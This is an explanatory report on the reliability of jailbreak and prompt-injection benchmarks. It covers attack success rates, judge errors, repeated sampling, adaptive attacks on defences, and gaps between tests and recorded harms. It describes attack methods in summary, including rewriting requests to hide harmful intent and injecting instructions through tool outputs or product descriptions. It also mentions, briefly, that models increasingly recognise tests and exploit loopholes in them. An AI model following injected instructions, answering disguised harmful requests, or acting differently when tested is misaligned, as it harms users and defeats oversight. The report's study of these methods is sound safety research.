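JailbreakBench's repository stores prompts and replies, so researchers can rescore old attacks with a better judge without running them again. The tested models always pick the most probable next token, so the same prompt should get the same reply each time.

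Chao and colleagues also report the number of queries each attack used alongside its success rate. Against the open model Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 80% of the requests and PAIR on 69%. But GCG used about 256,000 queries on average and PAIR used 34, so an attacker who pays for each query would probably choose PAIR. The query counts are incomplete, however, because the count of two for the random-search attack leaves out the queries used to prepare its prompt template.

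Some results hold even when the judging method changes. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, three judging methods disagreed about which attack was best, but when results were averaged over the attacks, all three ranked Vicuna as the easiest model to attack, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2.

Chouldechova and colleagues nevertheless argue that "standardization of the experimental setup is not enough". They say two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing and do so accurately. Whether the quantities are worth comparing depends on the threat model (s, D, C) and on how each study counts success.

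### Unequal numbers of tries

A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared a new attack method with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method succeeded on 89% of the requests and GCG on 31%, with the same judge scoring both.

The new method got 392 replies to each request, while GCG got one. The 392 came from collecting eight replies under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring model then chose the most promising reply, and the judge ruled on that one.

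If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Two methods that are equally good on each try could therefore score 1% and 98% if one gets a single try and the other gets 392. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using the many candidate prompts it produces during its search.

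To see how much the extra tries mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 49 replies to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random.

In a hypothetical example, a model under one setting always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Under a more random setting, it has a 20% chance of complying with each request on each try. The single-try rate is 20% under both settings. If each request is tried 49 times and complying once is enough to count, the rate stays at 20% under the first setting but approaches 100% under the second.

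Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues, and collected 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, with sampling set to be very random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. But the original comparison gave plain requests only one try, which produced a baseline of 31% and made the jailbreaks look much more useful.

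Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with 50 plain requests from AdvBench. Llama 2 7B complied with none of them on the first try. After 100 tries at the default setting of a popular program for running models, a keyword rule counted a success on every request, and a language-model judge counted one on half. An author who read the replies put the figure at roughly 42%, though without a written standard. So repetition alone got harmful answers to many of the requests, and many of the successes counted by the keyword rule were errors.

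They also reversed a ranking by changing how many replies each attack could collect. On Vicuna, one attack scored 64% and another 32% when the first could collect up to 25 replies and the second only one. When both could collect up to five, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The change also cut the first attack from five searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

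A shared benchmark can fix the number of tries, and JailbreakBench partly does so by making the tested models' replies repeatable. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that repeatable replies hide failures that ordinary users may encounter, because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. The setting that makes attacks easiest to compare is therefore not the best one for estimating how often a product fails.

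An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine versions of PAIR on Mistral-7B, using the same 100 HarmBench requests and the same judge each time. The success rates ranged from 17% to 69% and averaged 39.7%. A paper could honestly report any of the nine rates as the result for PAIR. Maple and colleagues want papers to report the best rate, the average, and the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded, which was at least 88% here.

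These additions would help, but they have weaknesses. The average depends on which versions a team chooses to include, and an attacker has no reason to use the weak ones. The combined rate rises partly because testing several versions gives the attacker several tries. TamperBench handles the problem for fine-tuning attacks by searching for the most damaging settings.

### When the judge makes different mistakes

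The second example from Chouldechova and colleagues concerns accuracy. Even if two studies use the same judge, its mistakes may favour one system over another. For an attack with one try per request, the average score is:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

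Suppose attacks really succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A, the expected score is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System B looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe. Testing more requests would make both scores more precise without bringing them closer to the true value of 0.5. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

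Published results suggest that judges can distort comparisons between models. The paper that introduced the random-search attack reports that both of its judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

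Chouldechova and colleagues also offer another explanation for HarmBench's finding that ASR falls as replies get longer. More text at the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless, so the judge may make different mistakes on long replies. If so, using a fixed reply length, as HarmBench does, makes scores more consistent but doesn't make them correct.

As with the MLCommons benchmark, a judge's published error rate may not apply to new replies. JailbreakBench's judge had a false positive rate of 11.6% on the labelled examples used to choose it. At that rate, it would probably have counted some of the PAIR attack's failures on Llama 2 as successes, but it gave PAIR a success rate of 0%. Researchers therefore can't use the published rate to correct every score on the leaderboard.

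The most detailed check so far is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to HarmBench requests. The replies came from four open models, which were given plain requests and four kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the reply. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

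These figures make automatic judges look worse than they are in general. The team labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The result is still worrying, because only flagged replies count towards an attack success rate. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, or about 22%.

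False alarms inflate an attack's measured success more when the attack gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. An attack that collects 1,000 harmless replies to a request then has a 63% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported attack success rate (ASR), but the lowest once the team corrected for false alarms. The correction multiplies the ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful, so it doesn't account for real successes that the judge missed.

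A fuller correction rearranges the earlier formula:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with two systems, this gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both, which is right. But it requires separate error rates for each system, and a team might measure them only once to save money. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why this is risky. If the team used the average rates from the example, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, the corrected results would be about 0.38 for system A and 0.62 for system B, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, using a shared correction led to high confidence that the wrong model was better.

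Measuring the rates separately takes a lot of labelling. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a comparison in which, even with 48 checked examples on each side, the corrected difference could lie anywhere from −0.146 to +0.197. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks, though neither this paper nor Fiedler's is about them.

### Requests that break no policy

Researchers can all use the same list of requests and still measure the wrong thing. Chu and colleagues designed 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. But without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, and with at least 80% in some categories, so either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful.

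Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless, such as one in the adult content category that asked for tips on using dating apps. They also checked all ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly violate the policy in one case and clearly would not in two, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without asking it to do so.

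In the example replies checked, Llama 3 refused the one clearly forbidden request. A model that refused only that request out of the ten would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% in this category if the judge counted every answer as a success. The original study had reported rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as surprising, given OpenAI's ban on political uses.

This check covers only one study's requests. StrongREJECT and HarmBench took more care to remove harmless requests, so the criticism probably applies less to their lists. But comparing categories is difficult with any of these lists, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If a model has an ASR of 60% on fraud and 30% on weapons, the fraud requests may have been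 easier to get answered.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

For defences, the largest problem is that a shared set of attacks stays the same while real attackers change theirs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for a user.

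Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They checked the attacks by hand because automated optimisation can produce attacks that score highly without achieving the attacker's goal.

A fixed set of attacks overstates how well a defence works, partly because the attacks existed before the defence. Developers can train the defence on those attacks or similar ones, and it may then block little else. A fixed attack also stays the same after it fails, whereas a real attacker can look at what went wrong and try something different.

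Old attacks may also have stopped working for reasons unrelated to the defence. Nasr and colleagues ran the standard attack from AgentDojo, a shared benchmark for prompt injection, on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence and with each of seven defences, and it never succeeded. Their adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, and between 47% and 81% of the time with a defence. A team using only the standard attack on this model would have reported a perfect result even for a useless defence, and could not have told which of the seven defences helped.

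The defences also had drawbacks that the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure. With a Llama model, a filter called PIGuard cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 100% to 61%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from about 57% to 31%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defences. The results depend heavily on whether one measures the share of submissions that succeeded or whether any succeeded. With one Gemini model, a defence called MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but some people still got through. That reduction would help a company that can block users after a few failed attempts, but it wouldn't be enough for a system that could do serious harm after a single success.

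Adaptive tests are more realistic, but they make defences harder to compare. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work and mostly kept the benchmark its developers had used. They warn that their figures are therefore not necessarily comparable across defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much of it that would take.

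Later work found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks in some settings. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with the small model Qwen3-4B, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap for a Llama model was 11.5 percentage points. But *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks were still far more successful than fixed ones against leading commercial models.

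Even a moderate gap between fixed and adaptive tests can change which defence looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The method that did better on fixed tests did worse against an adaptive attacker, who succeeded 57.4% of the time against it and 37.0% against the other.

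A benchmark can share a procedure for generating attacks instead of a fixed set of them. *AutoDojo* (2026), for example, generates new attacks for each defence. Many defences that blocked the standard attack gave much weaker protection against the generated ones. But in a few cases, mostly with weak defences, the generated attacks did worse than the standard attack. Adaptive tests like this one can therefore miss the worst case, so it makes sense to run both kinds of attack.

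It is also unclear how far Nasr and colleagues' result extends. They left out defences that plan an AI agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at defences that use fixed rules outside the model to control what it may do. It finds no evidence that these would fail in the same way, but also no independent adaptive testing across the whole group. *AutoDojo* got past some defences of this broad type, mainly those that also rely on a language model's judgement.

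### Which comparisons hold up

A shared benchmark is most useful for narrow comparisons, such as when a developer checks whether a new version of a model complies with fewer of the same prompts than the old one. If the number of tries and the settings are also the same, the main remaining worry is that the judge treats the two versions' replies differently.

The formula for expected ASR shows how large that effect can be. If two systems are equally safe, the gap between their expected scores is:

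gap = a × (difference in TPR) + (1 − a) × (difference in FPR)

This is a weighted average of the two differences, so it cannot exceed the larger difference. If human labels show that the judge's error rates differ by at most five percentage points between the two versions, judge error cannot explain a 30-point gap, but it could easily explain a three-point gap. This check requires enough labels from each version to measure the rates well.

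Researchers comparing attacks also need to allow each one the same number of tries, or report results for several limits on tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving plain requests as many tries as the jailbreak, which shows how much the jailbreak adds beyond simply repeating the request.

A fixed set of attacks can show that a defence fails, but not that it is strong, because a defence that blocks them all may only be blocking attacks that are out of date. Chao and colleagues accept this limit in their own benchmark, describing the success rate of reused attacks as only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A leaderboard based on such attacks can help researchers discard weak defences, but it is a poor guide to which of the remaining ones is best.

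## How far are the standard tests from the harms seen in use?

Even a fair comparison between two models may reveal little about the harm people suffer. It also needs construct validity, meaning that the score measures what people think it measures, and external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test, such as in a deployed product. A refusal rate on a hundred blunt requests could lack both, because the model may be responding to the wording rather than the danger, and its real users may make quite different requests.

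### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and counted what they test and how they score it:

- 81% cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance.
- 79% use the share of pass-or-fail outcomes as their main or only score.
- 89% use a fixed set of test data.
- 68% test single exchanges.
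- 34% state what they leave out.

The last count is less certain than the others because the paper describes it as a count of risks that benchmarks "uncover", but uses it to support its advice that designers should document what they exclude.

The four main jailbreak benchmarks mostly fit this description. They test single requests from fixed lists, and only StrongREJECT grades replies on a scale. Across the whole sample, only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. In most of the benchmarks without severity levels, an insulting joke and usable instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

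Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risks they test. The largest group, which accounts for the 81% figure, has 170 benchmarks for familiar problems with known triggers. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of risks that researchers already expect, such as new jailbreaks. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but usually left out of safety tests, and two are meant to reveal behaviour nobody had foreseen.

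That last number is low partly by definition, because a failure is no longer unforeseen once somebody can write test cases for it. Testing for familiar risks is reasonable, just as a car inspection should check the brakes even though everyone knows that brakes wear out. But it is a mistake to treat a pass as evidence that the whole product is safe.

Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "adversarial". They count any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, so the sample includes tests of bias and privacy as well as jailbreaks. Two authors tested the coding scheme on ten items and compared their labels. All five authors then divided up the benchmarks, a second author checked each one, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often the first and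 second coder agreed.

After Yu and colleagues had coded about 160 benchmarks, new ones no longer revealed new patterns. They coded 50 more to make sure, then stopped. This method is good for finding the range of practices but not for measuring how common each one is, and they describe their counts as "indicative trends". The large majorities are probably real, but the percentages do not describe research on jailbreaks, fine-tuning or backdoors in particular.

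### Repeated requests and alarming words

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if people came to think free public datasets were poor. But they publish their prompts and settings, so other researchers can check the results.

They first looked for repetition. They used a small language model to convert each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar these lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's items were near-identical to at least one other item, and at 0.99, over 11% were.

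In an equally large sample of school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, nearly 94% were unique at a looser threshold of 0.85, compared with about 11% of AdvBench. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, 16% at the same threshold, but its own comparison sample had only 3.5%.

A language model wrote most of AdvBench, which probably explains much of this. Many items also begin the same way, which can make two requests look more alike than they are, so the number of distinct requests depends on the rule for identifying duplicates. Golchin and Wetter kept 207 of the 520 requests after removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, while the HarmBench team had counted only 58 distinct behaviours.

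Repeated requests can distort a test's score considerably. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests are versions of the same request. A model that complies with those 30 and refuses everything else has a failure rate of 30%. A model that complies with ten unrelated requests has a failure rate of 10% and looks safer, even though it fails on more kinds of request.

Second, Golchin and Wetter argue that the datasets rely too heavily on overtly alarming language, including phrases that announce a criminal purpose, such as "without getting caught". They had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without this language while keeping the harmful intent, then gave both versions to ten models. They also ran the experiment on StrongREJECT, replacing one model with a newer version.

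| Dataset | Requests | Average ASR, original wording | Average ASR, alarming language removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench, standard behaviours | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Every model complied with far more requests once they were rewritten. On AdvBench, for example, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 0% to 81%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 2% to 83%.

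The exact size of the increase is less certain. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the replies, so it might have missed cases in which its rewriting had weakened the harmful intent. A reply to an original request only had to be unsafe to count, whereas a reply to a rewritten one also had to be of practical use. The second rule is stricter, but the judge also received a description of the original harmful aim, which may have led it to read more harm into ambiguous replies. Because the rewriting changed more than individual words, the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from vocabulary alone. Still, these problems seem unlikely to account for a rise of 70 or 80 percentage points.

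Golchin and Wetter claim more broadly that real attackers rarely use such blunt language. This is plausible, but they do not compare the datasets with a sample of real attacks. Jailbreak researchers can also reasonably reply that AdvBench is a list of goals, which the attack method is supposed to disguise. On that view, the rewriting is another effective jailbreak, and Golchin and Wetter also present it as one.

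The finding matters more when researchers test a model on the plain list, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, and treat its refusals as a measure of safety. A low score shows that the model refuses openly criminal requests, but not that it would refuse the same help to someone who asked more carefully.

### How often people make each request

Test sets also say little about how common each kind of request is. In the terms of the threat model (s, D, C), the mix of requests in a benchmark is a poor substitute for D, the distribution of requests that matter. Yu and colleagues illustrate this by weighting a model's failures:

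expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected frequency | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
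| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0015 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0090 | 901 |

The last two columns follow from the formula. Yu and colleagues print different results for two rows, 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content. They seem to have swapped the two categories, because a fuller table in the same paper reverses their refusal rates, and those rates produce 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence.

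The two categories look similar on refusal rates alone. But with the weights included, sexual content accounts for 85% of the expected failures in these four categories, or 90% with the rates from the fuller table.

The calculation has serious limits as a forecast. It multiplies a refusal rate from requests written for a test by the frequency of requests from ordinary users, which assumes that the model refuses both kinds of request equally often. A user's love scene and a test request for abusive material might both count as sexual content, but a model could easily refuse one and not the other. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so a reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves counts the same as an explicit story.

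In a second example, they use the method to estimate a financial cost, starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% attack success rate on HarmBench's copyright requests. They imagine a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages a day, or 3.65 million messages a year. If 1% of those are jailbreaks that ask for protected text, the model produces about 219 infringing replies a year. If 0.2% of those replies lead to a lawsuit and a typical award is $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

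The weakest part of the estimate is the 0.2% figure, which is US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices. Most infringing replies in a private chat would never attract a notice. Applying the figure to all of them implies a lawsuit about every two years against a service with 1,000 daily users, which seems far too high. Yu and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, but it usefully shows that the benchmark supplies just one of the numbers needed to estimate harm.

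Their most recent example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for advice on mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from the GPT model is about 14 times as great, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. Two products with the same test score may therefore not deserve the same attention, although the estimate reflects exposure and doesn't count teenagers who came to harm.

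### What people have recorded

Another way to check the tests is to compare them with records of actual misuse and failure. The clearest overlap is in cyberattacks, because the jailbreak benchmarks include many requests about hacking and malicious software.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of attacks by people using AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on a computer. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness but worked faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything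 it had seen.

A benchmark that grades the text a model writes when asked for malicious code would capture only a small part of this. Much of the danger came from an agent's speed and persistence over many steps, many of which would look normal in a legitimate security test. It is also unclear from Martin's description of the warning whether the attackers had to overcome any refusals. Some may have used a jailbreak or a fine-tuned model, while others may have found a model that did what they asked. So it is hard to tell which of the standard tests, if any, would have predicted the rise.

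Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that "orchestration", roughly the ability to coordinate AI systems in a larger operation, has replaced technical skill as the trait that separates high-risk from low-risk users. A test made of single requests can't measure that ability.

The benchmarks also only partly cover other common forms of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes well-documented cases of AI-generated scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. The jailbreak sets include requests about fraud, but they don't test whether the resulting message would deceive anyone. They also grade only text, so they can't detect a system that produces fake sexual images.

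*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by the type of harm and the main failure behind it. The most common harms were psychological or concerned how a child was depicted and treated. The main failure was more often in how people deployed, governed or misused a system than in the model itself.

Three of their cases show how far some harms are from a standard jailbreak test:

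- In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The victims had never used the app.
- In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot character. Jiao and colleagues point out that a conversation can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold.
- In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Nobody had been required to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

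The conclusion about failures depends partly on how Jiao and colleagues coded the cases. They recorded one main failure for each incident, the one closest to the harm. They coded the Spanish case as malicious use, although they noted that the tool did nothing to prevent images of identifiable children. The case counts as misuse even though a stronger safeguard in the tool might have prevented the harm. The coders also agreed only moderately on the type of failure, so Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional.

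Many recorded harms do not involve a language model. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a list of security risks with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list because they did not describe a weakness in a language model. They included mistaken identifications by facial recognition and discrimination by hiring software. The share is high partly because one of the collection's sources covers every kind of AI.

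The overlap between recorded harms and the jailbreak benchmarks is therefore uneven:

| Recorded harm | Closest match in the jailbreak benchmarks | What the benchmarks miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI agents | Requests for malicious code or hacking advice | Long operations made up of many ordinary steps |
| Scams and blackmail | Requests for help with fraud | Whether the text deceives anyone, and how widely people use it |
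| Fake sexual images of real people | Text requests for sexual content | Image generation, and victims who never used the system |
| Harm after months of talking to a chatbot | Requests about self-harm | Gradual influence with no single forbidden reply |
| A false alarm from a weapons detector | None | Other kinds of AI, and how institutions act on errors |

Tests can also cover harms that have not been seen in use. Researchers have built many tests for backdoors, yet the TrojAI programme's final report found no hidden triggers in real use. Benchmarks also cover biological weapons, a risk worth testing for before any incident occurs. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. If those safeguards work, there will be no incidents to count. A good set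 of tests therefore shouldn't simply cover each harm in proportion to how often it has been recorded.

### How reporting distorts the record

The record of AI incidents is a poor sample of what goes wrong. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections, had 869 incidents in January 2025 according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), and 1,366 by March 2026 according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The 57% increase could mean that AI caused more harm, or only that more journalists wrote about AI or volunteers submitted more of their articles.

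*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that most contributors to that database submit cases they happen to read about. A harm that never reaches the news is therefore unlikely to appear. The paper argues that reported totals are still a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many cases go unreported. That seems right, but it does not make the reported shares of different harms reliable.

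If there are 1,000 cases of fake intimate images and 100,000 AI-assisted scams in a year, and the press reports 10% of the image cases and 0.1% of the scams, a database of press reports will contain 100 of each. Someone comparing those counts would conclude that the two harms were equally common, when scams were actually a hundred times as common.

Jiao and colleagues face this problem too. About 86% of their incidents come from news reports collected by a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Their figures show which harms to children attract public attention, but not how often each occurs.

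Developers' reports have a different bias, because they cover only the users a company catches. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the 832 accounts in its analysis. People who download an open model have no account for a company to ban, and the NCSC's warning suggests that this group matters.

Victims may not know that AI played a part either. The security company Sophos reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data defenders collect. In one unusual case, Sophos could prove AI use only because the attackers' development software was still on a device it could examine. Sophos thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any company can show. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security products, but AI use is still hard to prove.

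Failures by AI agents may be especially hard to study. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four public incident collections and proposes a new one for agents. Of these four, only the AI Incident Database has fields for a system's autonomy or the causes of a failure, and both are optional. Researchers building tests from past agent failures would often have to work out from news reports what the agent had done.

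### Agents and the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. Poor coverage is one source of this gap, and the systems' own behaviour can widen it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A pre-release test could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if it covered the right subject.

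One response is to place the danger inside an ordinary task. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 750 simulated jobs in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. In one example, nobody asked the agent to do anything harmful, but a manipulated product description misled it into ordering food that contained an allergen, even though it knew about the customer's allergy.

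Each job included an attack at one of five points: the user's instructions, the surrounding environment, the agent's memory, the output of its software tools, or the instructions that govern the whole system. A language model judged whether the agent had broken a specific safety rule, and two people checked each verdict and changed fewer than 5% of them. Overall, attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the agent.

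The results varied greatly with the point of attack. In the food delivery jobs, attacks through the user's instructions succeeded 20.3% of the time on average, and attacks through the environment 11.1%. Adding the safety rules to the agent's instructions cut these rates to 4.6% and 4.4%. Even with the rules added, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 45.3% of the time, and attacks through the governing instructions 43.4%. The agents seemed to trust information from inside their own system much more than information from outside it.

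Asking agents to reason before acting did not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues compared four models with and without explicit reasoning. Reasoning made all four more vulnerable to altered governing instructions in all three types of job, by up to 42 percentage points. Reasoning helped in some other cases. For example, it made Claude Haiku 4.5 eight points less vulnerable to false memories in each type of job, though with 50 jobs per comparison, that is a difference of only four jobs.

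The overall range of 25% to 60% needs the same care as an average over harm categories, because each point of attack makes up a fifth of the jobs even though the attackers are not equally plausible. Anyone can send an agent a misleading instruction, and a dishonest seller can edit a product description, but only someone who controls the system can change its governing instructions. A delivery company worried about dishonest sellers would learn more from the 11.1% figure than from the overall rate.

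*Risky-Bench* is closer to real use than a list of forbidden questions, and Zheng and colleagues report that models which looked safe on an earlier benchmark of openly malicious tasks could still do badly on theirs. But it keeps some features that Yu and colleagues criticise, including pass-or-fail scoring and predefined risks. Another language model also plays the customers, so an agent that can recognise a test might recognise this one.

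## Do developers and governments rely on these benchmarks?

The weaknesses of the standard tests matter more if companies use those tests to decide which models are safe to release, or if regulators accept the results as proof of safety. Neither seems to have happened much so far. Developers of the leading models rely mainly on private tests, and the new AI laws mostly leave the choice of test to the developer.

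### What users and builders of benchmarks report

For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about AI benchmarks in general. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. They all used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about how much a better score mattered. One researcher said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. A software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark.

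Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A drop could send a team back to look for a mistake, and a research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good score usually just meant the model went on to further checks. Another engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people.

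One participant, who built safety tests for a company, found public benchmarks unsuitable because the company had its own policy on what counts as unsafe. The same objection applies to HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which draw on several companies' policies and so don't exactly match any one company's.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, put similar questions to five people who build safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026. The interviewees were often unsure whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any company had adopted it.

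The participants in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests, user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. One participant suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

The lack of feedback also affected maintenance. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and that person gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because they assumed AI companies would soon train on any published prompt. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One had originally intended to, but saw little reason to continue without knowing whether anyone was using the benchmark.

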